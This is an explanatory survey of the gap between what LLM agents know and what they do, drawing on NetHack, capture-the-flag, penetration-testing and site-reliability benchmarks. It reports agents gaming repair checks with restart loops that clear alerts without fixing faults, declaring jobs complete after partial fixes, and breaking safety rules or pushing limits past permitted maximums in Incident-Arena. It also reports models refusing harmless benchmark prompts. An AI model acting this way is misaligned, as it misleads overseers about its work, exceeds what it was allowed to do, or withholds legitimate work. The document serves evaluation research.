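# The Gap Between Knowing How and Doing in LLM Agents

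## What it means for an agent to know and to do

The knowing-doing gap in language model agents is the failure to act correctly when the model has shown that it knows the correct action or procedure. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, at first mostly answered questions. Companies now also let them operate computers, where the gap matters in practice, especially in system administration and computer security. A model that correctly explains a repair or a break-in may be unable to carry it out, so anyone who judges an agent by its explanations alone can overrate it. They can also underrate it, since agents sometimes succeed at tasks they explain badly.

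Suppose a small hotel's booking site stops responding. The owner asks a model how to fix it, and the model gives sound advice: read the service's log to find out why it stopped, fix the cause, restart the service, and load the site to confirm that it works. The owner then gives the model access to the server and asks it to do the job. The model restarts the service without opening the log. The service stops again within a minute for the same reason, and the model restarts it four more times, then reports that the site is back. The site is still down, and each of the model's mistakes goes against the advice it gave minutes earlier.

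### Agents and their test grounds

In the second half of that story, the model worked as an agent, which means it ran in a loop of reading the situation, issuing a command and seeing the result. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents in much the same way in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, but add that agents use the feedback to adapt what they do next.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold (van Duijn and colleagues say "harness"), turns that text into action. The scaffold assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and records what has happened so far. A tool call is text in an agreed format that the scaffold treats as a request to run a program, search a file or open a web page. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they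 answer or act. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token budget limits how many they may use in one attempt. An unaided run is an attempt with no human help after the start.

Security researchers use two kinds of test environment. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a whole attack or defence can run without harming anyone. For system administration, the usual equivalent is a broken machine with an automatic check at the end. All of these tests show clearly what the agent did but not what it knew, because an agent that never finds the flag may have lacked the knowledge or may have had it and not used it.

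### Four things that researchers count as knowing

To show a gap, then, a study needs separate evidence of knowledge. Researchers accept four quite different kinds, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which one they use.

The loosest test is to ask the model questions about the procedure. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) did this for NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. It put five questions to seven models in a separate conversation and compared their answers with their play. GPT-4o correctly called rotten food very dangerous, then often died in the game from eating it. Models also climbed the stairs on the first level even though they could explain that this ends the game at once. These models date from 2024, so their play doesn't show how current systems would play, but the design shows why a quiz tends to produce a wide gap between knowing and doing.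 Asking whether rotten food has consequences directs the model to the relevant fact, and nothing does that for a player choosing among dozens of commands mid-game.

Writing out the plan requires more, since the model has to recall the steps unprompted and put them in order. The remaining gap is whatever goes wrong between a good plan and its execution, including surprises that no plan written in advance could cover. Models can also fail when nothing unexpected happens. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked models to explain how to compare two decimal numbers, which they did flawlessly. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o then both answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11.

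An even stricter test is whether the model can state the right next action at the moment of acting. To do so, it must read the current situation as well as remember the procedure, so a subsequent failure to act correctly is hard to blame on ignorance. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found such failures in a simple gambling task, where a model worked out the best option 87% of the time but still often chose another. Knowing the facts of a situation is not enough to pass this test. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired each decision with factual questions about the same state. On text-based household tasks, one system read the state almost perfectly, yet telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, while no number of extra facts produced the same gain.

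In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In the median case, its preferred move had settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement. A next action stated this late may therefore report a choice the model has already made. If so, agreement between the statement and the action is weak evidence that knowledge guided the action.

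The remaining kind of evidence comes from the numerical activity inside the model, which researchers study by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact off it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) applied a probe to a model with 7 billion parameters that was reading medical cases written by physicians. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, the probe ranked the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time, while the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. The gap is surely large, but 53 points is not strictly its size, because the first number measures ranking and the second measures the share of hazards detected.

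A deeper problem is that a model can contain information that has no effect on what it does. Okcu and colleagues stress this and offer evidence. When they transplanted reasoning text from one decision into another, the model's forced move followed the text, whereas editing the model's internal activity gave them only limited control over the move. A probe can show that information is available to the model, but not whether the model uses it.

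In the hotel example, the model passes the quiz and writes a good plan. Suppose someone asks it before the fourth restart what it should do next, and it answers "restart the service". The run is a clear example of the gap if we judge the model's knowledge by the quiz or the plan, but not if we judge it by the answer it gives at that moment, since it no longer has the right answer to act on.

### The follow-through rate

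Whichever standard a study adopts, the quantity of interest is the follow-through rate, P(right action | right knowledge shown). This is the share of cases in which the model took the right action, among those where it showed the right knowledge. Many comparisons instead report a quiz score minus a task score. A hypothetical set of 100 failed services shows how the two measures differ.

| | Service restored | Service not restored | Total |
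|---|---|---|---|
| Explained correctly | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Explained wrongly | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The agent failed to use its knowledge 30 times, although its quiz score of 80 is only 20 higher than its task score of 60. The difference is smaller because the task score also counts ten services that the agent restored after a wrong explanation. A lucky restart is sometimes enough to do this. The follow-through rate is 50/80, or 62.5%.

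The two scores alone don't determine that rate. With 80 right explanations and 60 repairs, the number of cases with both can be anything from 40 to 60, so the rate can be anything from 50% to 75%. The rate can be low even when the scores are equal. An agent with 60 right explanations and 60 repairs may have both in as few as 20 cases, for a follow-through rate of one third. Measuring the rate requires testing knowledge and action on the same cases. The bottom row is useful too, because it shows that the agent with 80 right explanations also restored half of the services it explained wrongly. Its success rate was therefore only 12.5 percentage points higher when its explanation was correct.

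Agents sometimes succeed without knowledge. In Paglieri and colleagues' questionnaire, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a wrong answer about the danger of overeating, but it avoided overeating in play. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They asked 18 models which tools a task required, recorded which tools the models then called, and scored both against the correct set. On tasks that needed no tool, one version of the Qwen3 model scored 8 for its judgement and 45 for its behaviour. Subtracting the behaviour score from the judgement score gives a gap of minus 37 points, which makes no sense as a measure of unused knowledge.

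Subtraction does much less harm when nearly every judgement is right, because hardly any cases are left in the bottom row. On tasks that did need outside tools, the same Qwen3 version almost always identified the right tools, scoring 98.7 for judgement, but it scored only 57.3 for behaviour. The version that reasons before acting scored 97.7 for judgement and 97.2 for behaviour, so it almost always identified the right tools and used them.

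*PaperGuide* (2026) calculates a true follow-through rate, which is how often a model that has identified the best option also chooses it. In its test, a model computed scores for three options and then picked one. The trained model, PaperGuide-7B, identified the best option in 16.5% of steps and both identified and chose it in 8.3%, a rate of 50.3%. For the comparison model, the figures were 13.7% and 5.7%, a rate of 41.6%. The trained model looks very slightly worse if the two figures are subtracted instead, with unused knowledge in 8.2% of steps against 8.0%. Both rates are based on the small minority of steps where the models computed correctly, so they describe little beyond follow-through on this one task.

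### Where the term comes from

The phrase comes from management research. In *The Knowing-Doing Gap*, Pfeffer and Sutton (2000) asked why companies so often fail to do what they already know they should. Pfeffer traces the idea to a man who told him after a talk that the advice was common sense he already knew. When asked whether his company had put it into practice, the man said, "No, of course not." One of their cases was General Motors, which learned better ways to build cars through its Saturn division and a joint venture with Toyota, then failed to spread them to the rest of the firm.

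Paglieri and colleagues used the phrase for language models in November 2024. A month later, *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) applied it to models that could discuss chess with detailed expert knowledge but struggled to play legal moves. Neither paper cites Pfeffer and Sutton, and Schmied and colleagues, who later used the term, credit it to these two papers. The management book supplied a name at most. The causes it describes, such as fear and rivalry between colleagues, are specific to organisations and don't explain the behaviour of a single model at a command line.

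Ruoss and colleagues cite the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A person can recite every rule and maxim of chess and still play badly, because playing well is a skill that shows only in the moves they make.

### Rival explanations

A low follow-through rate does not identify the cause of the failures. At least six different faults would leave the hotel's site down even after a perfect explanation, and they call for different remedies.

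The knowledge may be shallow. A model trained on thousands of repair guides can reproduce one without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts and measured how often a model that defined a concept correctly then answered questions about its use incorrectly. The rate was high for every model. Zhang goes further, arguing that training to predict the next word leaves explaining and executing as separate, unconnected patterns, and that larger models will not help. But Zhang studied models without tools, and the argument applies only partly to agents because they can, for example, use a calculator instead of doing arithmetic internally.

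Alternatively, the model's knowledge may be sound but it chooses badly, for instance by repeating a familiar command when another is needed. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* finds that the gap is the main source of error in every strong system it tested, and that it is "not one phenomenon". Depending on the system and the situation, the model failed to combine facts it had, followed an irrelevant cue or picked the wrong sub-goal. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. If choice is the problem, this should narrow the gap without teaching the model any new facts.

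Small errors may also add up. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right completes a hundred-step job only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent and it never repairs them. The odds get worse if models are prone to self-conditioning, which means making more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones. This is one reason evaluators measure a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human before the model's success rate falls below a stated level, such as 50%.

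Other faults lie largely outside the model. Its tools may be bad, or the test may require an exact format. Ruoss and colleagues, for example, rejected moves that were correct in substance but written in the wrong format, because imitating the format was part of their test. The model's token budget may also be too small. In the same study, a limit of 2,048 output tokens would have severely degraded the results of OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, so Ruoss and colleagues allowed them 8,192.

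Finally, the model or its provider may refuse the task. Google's Gemini models scored 0% on one set of text adventures in Paglieri and colleagues' tests because Google's interface flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. In a table of results, that zero looks the same as inability. This confusion is especially likely in security tests, since developers train many models to decline requests that resemble an attack.

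## Security tests that compare knowledge with performance

Security researchers usually look for the knowing-doing gap by comparing a model's score on a quiz with the share of hacking challenges it can solve. Models score high on the quiz and much lower on the challenges, but part of the difference comes from the quiz's format and the difficulty of the chosen challenges.

### CTFKnow

Players who solve a capture-the-flag task often publish a write-up of how they did it. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned such write-ups into a quiz called CTFKnow. They collected write-ups from more than 700 competitions, kept 1,084 detailed ones, and had GPT-4 extract up to two pieces of technical knowledge from each. GPT-4 then wrote a four-option question about each piece. The researchers used a DeepSeek model to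 filter out material it judged unreliable, which left 1,996 questions. They made an open-ended version of each question by deleting the options and changing "which of the below" to "what", bringing the total to 3,992.

Five models from 2023 and 2024 took the quiz, and five undergraduate-level CTF players answered a random sample of it.

| | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 50.7% |
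| Llama-3-70b | 86.5% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79.2% | 30.4% |
| Student players (sample) | 63.3% | 32.7% |

Every model's score fell by more than a third without the answer options. Llama-3-70b, which had almost tied with GPT-4o, finished 14 points behind it. Ji and colleagues conclude that the models have most of the relevant knowledge but are poor at matching it to specific situations. The matching got worse as the challenges behind the questions got harder. GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the open-ended questions drawn from the easiest challenges, but only about 45% of those from the hardest.

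Each question appears both with and without answer options. GPT-4o got 1,753 right with options and 1,012 without, so on at least 741 questions it could pick the right answer from a list but couldn't produce it. Blind guessing doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4o missed 984 open-ended questions, and random picks among four options would have gotten only about 246 of those right.

However, a test-taker can do better than blind guessing without knowing the technique. GPT-4 wrote the wrong options under instructions to include "very obvious mistakes", so that nobody could dispute the right answer. A test-taker who spots those mistakes can find the right option by elimination.

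Answer options can contain strong clues to the correct choice even without deliberate mistakes. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge where guessing yields 25%. On MMLU-Pro, for which GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options, it scored 41% where guessing yields 10%. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, it scored 61%. GPT-4 also wrote CTFKnow's options, but Ji and colleagues do not report testing whether they can be answered without the questions. The small model's scores also show only that options contain usable clues, and GPT-4o may not have relied on them.

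The students' scores also fell by about half without the answer options, much like the models' scores. This is another reason for doubt, because nobody would infer that the students had mastered the material but couldn't apply it. Recalling an answer is harder than recognising one. Recent models show the same effect on news questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 questions with and without answer options, and the loss without them ranged from about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22% for GPT-4o-mini.

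CTFKnow's drop is much larger than that, and harsh grading may account for some of it. GPT-4-Turbo graded the open-ended answers and was told to accept one only if it would achieve exactly the same effect as the reference answer without modification, so an answer with the right idea but one slip in a command scored zero. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that the gap between formats grew steadily as the researchers graded free answers more strictly. GPT-4o's true knowledge of CTFKnow's material therefore probably lies between 50.7% and 87.8%, but the published scores don't narrow that range.

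### The contrast between 87.83% and 19.5%

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o's score of 87.83% on CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions with a 19.5% success rate on actual CTF tasks, and concludes that the main bottleneck is applying knowledge rather than storing it.

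The first figure is correct, but the second appears nowhere in Ji and colleagues' paper. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, not GPT-4o, and it solved 39 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set drawn from the picoCTF competition. The survey's 19.5% is 39 divided by 200, and its 36.5% for an improved agent is 73 divided by 200, where the original paper reports 73 of 100. The survey most likely used the wrong number of tasks, since the paper's other task set has 200.

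With the model and the arithmetic corrected, the gap is 47 percentage points (85.9% against 39%) instead of 68. It falls to 13 points if we replace the 85.9% with GPT-4-Turbo's open-ended score of 51.9%.

Even those 13 points don't measure unused knowledge, because the quiz and the tasks cover different material. The CTFKnow quiz draws on large international competitions such as DEF CON's and Google's, while the picoCTF tasks are aimed at learners. Someone could easily answer a question about one puzzle and fail a different puzzle that needs a technique they have never seen.

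The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. With the tools that Ji and colleagues added, GPT-4-Turbo solved 73% of InterCode-CTF but only 9% of the NYU CTF Dataset, which is harder. Subtracting these rates from the same multiple-choice score gives a gap of 13 points on InterCode-CTF and 77 on the NYU set, even though the model's knowledge was the same.

The same problem affects comparisons of newer models. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested several models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, including two from Alias Robotics, the security company where most of the team works. GPT-5 scored 87% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice security quiz, but solved only 28% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of fairly advanced CTF challenges. It solved 58% of the tasks in an easier set.

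Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude from results like these that knowledge of security doesn't imply the ability to attack or defend. The CyberMetric quiz is indeed a poor guide to ability. The four models with scores on both tests were within two points of one another on CyberMetric, but they ranged from 10% to 31% on Cybench. However, nearly every model passes the quiz, so a pass doesn't show that a model had the particular knowledge a task needed. Some of the failures may be due to gaps in knowledge that the quiz was too easy to reveal.

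Other quizzes suggest that this happens. *CyberCertBench* (2026), which bases its questions on professional certification exams, found high accuracy on concepts and much lower accuracy on the procedures for particular vendors' products. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were good at recalling facts, less reliable at applying or analysing them, and weakest at evaluating and creating designs. An agent that understands firewalls in general but doesn't know how to configure the specific one it is working with will fail for lack of knowledge, even if it scored well on the concepts.

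### Weaknesses that agents found but could not use

Better evidence comes from checking whether an agent found the weakness in each task it failed. Ji and colleagues did this for InterCode-CTF, giving partial credit when the agent identified the weakness and a valid approach but never recovered the flag. In the benchmark's original environment, GPT-4-Turbo found the weakness in 48 tasks and solved 39 of them (81%).

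This gap is far smaller than the quiz comparison suggests. Of the 61 failures, only nine came after the agent had found the weakness, and five of those were in cryptography. In the other 52, the agent never had a correct idea to follow. The rate is slightly inflated because it counts every solved task as one where the agent had the right idea, including any solved by luck.

Much of the agent's apparent failure to match knowledge to situation on these tasks came from its working environment, because an agent has to be able to inspect a task before it can recognise anything in it. When Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo better tools and no extra knowledge, it found the weakness in 76 tasks instead of 48. They attribute their quiz results to poor matching, but that doesn't explain all 52 failures.

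Agents with good ideas also failed because of poor environments. Ji and colleagues found in the logs of earlier InterCode-CTF runs that many agents failed because a software library was missing and they couldn't fix the installation errors. Others wrote a complete script but couldn't debug it. In one cryptography task, the agent knew which calculation it needed but chose slow ways of doing it and ran out of time.

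### AutoPenBench

*AUTOPENBENCH* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) divides each task into milestones and records the share that the agent reaches. This distinguishes an agent that never found the weakness from one that failed at the last step. Both would score zero on a test that counts only captured flags. The benchmark has 22 basic tasks modelled on security courses and 11 built around publicly known vulnerabilities in real software.

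They chose the model by testing six candidates five times each on one of the simplest tasks. GPT-4o succeeded every time, GPT-4-Turbo succeeded twice, and the other four never did. OpenAI's o1-preview failed mainly because its safety training led it to refuse, while GPT-4o-mini completed 55% of the steps but failed because it didn't follow the required output format.

In the full test, the GPT-4o agent worked alone and failed 16 of the 22 basic tasks and 10 of the 11 real-world ones. It still reached an average of 40% of the milestones on the basic tasks it failed. Gioacchini and colleagues' descriptions of these failures show that the agent had found the weakness in eight of the 16. It found the weakness in all four cryptography tasks but solved none of them. In one, it recovered the secret key but submitted an answer missing the last two characters.

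The agent solved six tasks and found a weakness but did not use it in eight others, a follow-through rate of about 43%. This is roughly half the rate from Ji and colleagues' count, but neither rate is precise with so few tasks. Ji and colleagues also set a higher standard by requiring a valid approach, whereas some of the eight cases here involve only noticing where a program was vulnerable. An agent can see that an encryption scheme is weak without knowing how to break it. Gioacchini and colleagues suspect that this is part of why the agent struggles with cryptography, since blogs and forums document cryptographic attacks less fully and the model may have learned less about them.

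The drop from discovery to completion is sharper in the real-world tasks, where the agent selected the right published exploit for about five of the 11 targets but completed only one task. Choosing the right exploit is stronger evidence of knowledge than spotting a flaw, so these few cases are among the benchmark's clearest examples of a knowing-doing gap. However, many of the failures in these tasks began earlier, when the agent relied on network scan output and didn't look closely enough to identify the application.

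The knowledge an agent showed also varied between attempts. When Gioacchini and colleagues ran one of the harder basic tasks ten times, the agent detected the weakness in only three runs. A single run can therefore understate what a model is able to recognise.

### DeepRed

DeepRed, the benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), applies partial credit to newer models and longer tasks. It has ten challenges, each a complete virtual machine to break into, with a sequence of checkpoints derived from a public write-up. Ten models attempted each challenge three times, with a limit of 60 steps and access to a filtered web search.

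GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of the checkpoints on average. MiniMax-M1 came second with 22%, and Nemotron-3 Nano came last with 5%. The other seven, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, Devstral 2512 and Grok Code Fast 1, fell between 12% and 21%. The researchers excluded any model that cost more than $10 per million output tokens, so these results don't show what the strongest models could do at the time. The newest models do far better on security tasks.

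The best model's 35% measures partial progress, not the share of challenges it solved. In preliminary tests no agent fully solved any of the ten challenges, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown almost no difference between the models. The checkpoints show that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, many repeated failing commands or started over. Agents rarely saved intermediate results, so they had to redo work. Some gained ordinary access to a machine and then searched for the flag without first getting the administrator rights they needed.

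Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the main bottlenecks are poor planning over many steps, weak use of memory and failure to adapt after a setback. They do not consider basic tool use or knowledge of the tools the main problem, because most models could issue commands and inspect files. The agents' behaviour fits this diagnosis, and they could look up facts they lacked through web search.

But DeepRed doesn't test knowledge separately, and an agent can know the tools without knowing what a given machine requires. Agents completed about 25% of the checkpoints on the easiest challenge, which follows a common attack pattern, and about 10% on the hardest, which requires less conventional discovery. Either weak planning or shallow knowledge of uncommon techniques could explain the difference.

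Checkpoint scores can also make an agent look closer to success than it is, because early checkpoints often involve routine reconnaissance. In PentestEval, another benchmark described by He and colleagues, the average score on separate stages was 0.41, but fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of whole attacks. DeepRed's scores also depend on language models, which summarise the logs and decide which checkpoints an agent reached. The best pairing of models agreed with human raters at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, close to the 0.78 agreement among the human raters. Most other pairings did worse, and some did worse than chance.

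### What a sound paired test would need

CTFKnow provides questions, while AutoPenBench and DeepRed provide tasks, but the questions don't match the tasks. A sound test would ask about the same machines that the agent must attack. For each machine, researchers would show the model what an agent could have learned so far and ask for the next step. They would then run the agent on that machine and calculate the follow-through rate. Checkpoints like DeepRed's would be good points at which to ask, since they also show where the agent stalls.

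Testers should ask the questions in separate copies of the conversation, because asking an agent about its next step could prompt it to take that step. They must also use the same model version and reasoning settings for the questions and the task. The survey instead compared GPT-4o's quiz score with GPT-4-Turbo's task result. Repeating both the questions and the task would show whether the model reaches the right answer reliably or only sometimes.

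The questions should be open-ended, and the grading should accept any method that would work. Such grading is now practical at scale. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues had a small language model compare free answers with a reference answer. Its grades matched the true results with an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.26 for multiple-choice results. Security questions are harder to grade because several attacks may succeed, so experts would have to check a sample of the model's grades.

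The tasks should also be newer than the model's training data. He et al. cite a comparison between a standard task set and live competitions. It found 71 cases where agents had recalled a flag from training instead of solving the task. Memorised write-ups could also inflate the quiz score.

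## Tests of system administration and IT operations

When an agent repairs a computer system, researchers can score its diagnosis, which shows what it knows, separately from its fix, which shows what it can do. Both scores concern the same fault, so they come close to the paired test that security research still lacks.

Most of these tests cover site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. A typical service consists of many small programs spread over several machines. Kubernetes, a widely used management system, starts, connects and restarts these programs. Researchers set up such a service with simulated users, break part of it and ask the agent to restore the service. The agent can read logs, performance figures and traces, which record the path of each user request through the programs.

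Diagnosing a live fault takes more than textbook knowledge. Rootly, a company building its own operations agent, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SRE-skills-bench, a quiz about this kind of work, and the model scored 90.4%. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), the same model correctly diagnosed faults in a running system in at most 73% of runs.

### How testers decide that a system works again

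Microsoft Research and three universities published AIOpsLab, an early live benchmark, in 2025. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) says that before AIOpsLab there was no standard way to check whether an agent could reliably diagnose a crash. AIOpsLab deploys a cloud service, injects a fault and generates user traffic, according to *RIVA* (2026). The agent's task is to detect that something is wrong, locate the fault, find its root cause or repair it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) notes that a repair passes if every service is up afterwards.

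AIOpsLab scores these four tasks in isolation. Clark and colleagues object that in real work the evidence from each step shapes the next. Scoring the tasks separately also limits what AIOpsLab can be used to learn about the knowing-doing gap, since a score on the repair task doesn't show whether the agent would have acted on its own diagnosis.

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) based the SRE scenarios in *ITBench* on real incidents in their own software products. The agent works on a Kubernetes system running an application such as a demonstration web shop. It can request information in plain language, and a tool translates the requests into commands. The diagnosis score depends on the agent finding the faulty component and the resulting chain of failures. The repair counts as successful when the alert that started the incident clears.

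In the first version, from February 2025, agents resolved 13.8% of 42 site reliability engineering (SRE) scenarios, 25.2% of 50 compliance and security scenarios, and neither of the two cost management scenarios. Jha and colleagues later expanded the set to 102 scenarios, and the SRE resolution rate fell to 11.4%.

An alert can clear without a real repair. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. The useless restarts in the hotel example could have passed the same way.

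The 2026 scores for ITBench's successor cover only diagnosis, so they don't show whether agents would have acted on what they found. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), an agent examines saved records of 59 incidents and lists the components that caused each one. It gets zero for missing any root cause, and half credit for naming a single true cause plus one component that wasn't a cause. Claude Opus 4.7 led in May 2026 with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46%. Longer investigations didn't lead to higher scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns.

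SREGym has 90 problems and tougher checks. The agent can run any Kubernetes command, and it submits a written diagnosis, then the repaired system. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began. At least seven answers must be yes for the diagnosis to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the grades matched a human expert's 95% of the time. A repair passes only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again. Clark and colleagues judge the system's health partly by whether users' requests succeed.

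### Repair with and without a correct diagnosis

SREGym scores diagnosis and repair in the same run, so its results show how often agents repair the problems they diagnose correctly. Clark and colleagues tested three scaffolds: Stratus, designed for site reliability engineering, and the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Each agent attempted every problem three times.

| | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Repair after correct diagnosis | Repair after wrong diagnosis |
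|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

The follow-through rate ranges from 68% to 89%, so agents usually repaired the faults they had diagnosed correctly. Stratus with Kimi K2.5 scored the same on diagnosis and repair, yet it failed to repair about a third of the faults it had diagnosed correctly.

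Agents also repaired many faults after a wrong diagnosis. Some matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried again. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Some of these agents may have reached the correct diagnosis by the end, but only the one they submitted before starting the repair was graded.

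Agents repair faults more often after diagnosing them correctly, and Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the diagnosis guides the repair. It probably does, but some faults are easier both to diagnose and to fix, so the repair rate would be higher after a correct diagnosis even if agents ignored their diagnoses.

The gap between diagnosis and repair is widest on 13 problems that involve kinds of failure missing from the older benchmarks. Claude Code repaired the system in 74.4% of runs on these problems, diagnosed the failure correctly in 38.5%, and did both in 28.2%. Some of these failures have two interacting causes, and a correct diagnosis must name both. Agents sometimes found only one cause, fixed it and restarted the affected programs, which was enough to restore the system.

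Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, report a much wider gap. They gave models the records of 302 incidents and asked for a diagnosis and a repair plan. Even when their five best-equipped models correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For example, a model may recognise that a service can't look up another's network address (a DNS fault) but then propose restarting the service, which leaves the lookup broken.

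Much of this gap comes from DNS faults and from how strictly the researchers grade plans. All five models scored zero on all 96 DNS incidents. Without those incidents, the best model's share of valid plans rises from 60% to 88%. A valid plan has to specify details such as which dependency to repair, and the plans for DNS incidents often omitted the dependency.

Some of the failures may also reflect missing knowledge. Qi and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the correct diagnosis of each incident, prescribing a standard repair for each type of fault. The rule produced a valid plan only 59.9% of the time, so knowing the service and the fault type often isn't enough to determine the repair. The researchers also ran one model's plans on a live system, but counted a recovery only if they had already graded the plan as valid. The live test confirms that the accepted plans work, but not that the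 rejected ones would have failed.

### A correct idea that an agent abandoned

The follow-through rate counts only the diagnoses that agents submit, so it misses correct ideas that they drop along the way. Clark and colleagues describe such a case. The fault was an invalid password on a running database, and a program that depended on the database kept crashing because it couldn't log in. The failure unfolded as follows:

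1. The agent saw the crashes, noticed that the program had a low memory limit, and suspected that it was running out of memory.
2. It also saw that a basic network check reached the database while the program's own connection failed. The database was therefore up and reachable, which fits a rejected login much better than a memory shortage.
3. In one run, it repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the database password as a possible cause.
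4. It submitted the memory shortage as its diagnosis anyway.

The agent had the decisive evidence and had named the right cause, but it kept its initial assumption about the state of the system. A test login could have shown whether that assumption was correct. Whether this is a knowing-doing gap depends on what counts as knowing, since the agent considered the correct explanation but never committed to it.

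Clark and colleagues found that agents throughout their tests had the same habit of treating the first plausible anomaly as the cause and reading later evidence as support for it. In another problem, an agent blamed a low memory limit and raised it, although the real fault was a missing setting in a program it never inspected. Adding brief, harmless disturbances to the system made this worse, and reduced every agent's share of correct diagnoses by 2 to 11 percentage points.

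### Correct repairs that still failed

An agent can also fail after carrying out the right repair. In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues tested ten models on 20 tasks in realistic business applications, over 3,000 runs in total. Each agent had one hour and narrow permissions. After it finished, the researchers kept simulated users active for three minutes to see whether the service had recovered. They also restarted the affected program or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair lasted. They failed any agent that had made changes outside its task. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 59% of its runs across all reasoning settings and about 64% at its best setting.

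The researchers could check whether an agent had taken every action in the reference solution, though they did not grade diagnoses. Agents took all of these actions in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those runs passed.

In about half of the 672 failures, the agent had made the repair but the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent stopped while a backlog was still clearing. More often it didn't clean up damage the fault had caused, such as duplicate records. In nearly all the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule. In 145 runs it moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe. In 38 runs it fixed a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

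On tasks with several faults, agents also stopped after making only part of the fix in 595 runs, and in 549 of those they declared the job complete. More reasoning helped little, if at all. Among the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error, while the cost more than doubled.

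Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. On 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that took at least five minutes. But an agent may keep working because it can see that something is still wrong, so the failing repair may cause the delay rather than the reverse.

### Command-line tasks that score only the result

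Some tests record only whether the agent succeeded, so researchers have to work out from its commands why it failed. Bakker and Hastings (2025) tried this in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, with GPT-4o playing Bandit, an online game that teaches beginners the Linux command line. The model solved 18 of the 25 levels their scaffold could handle, and two more after hints that told it only which file to look at. A human player could have worked that out from the level number.

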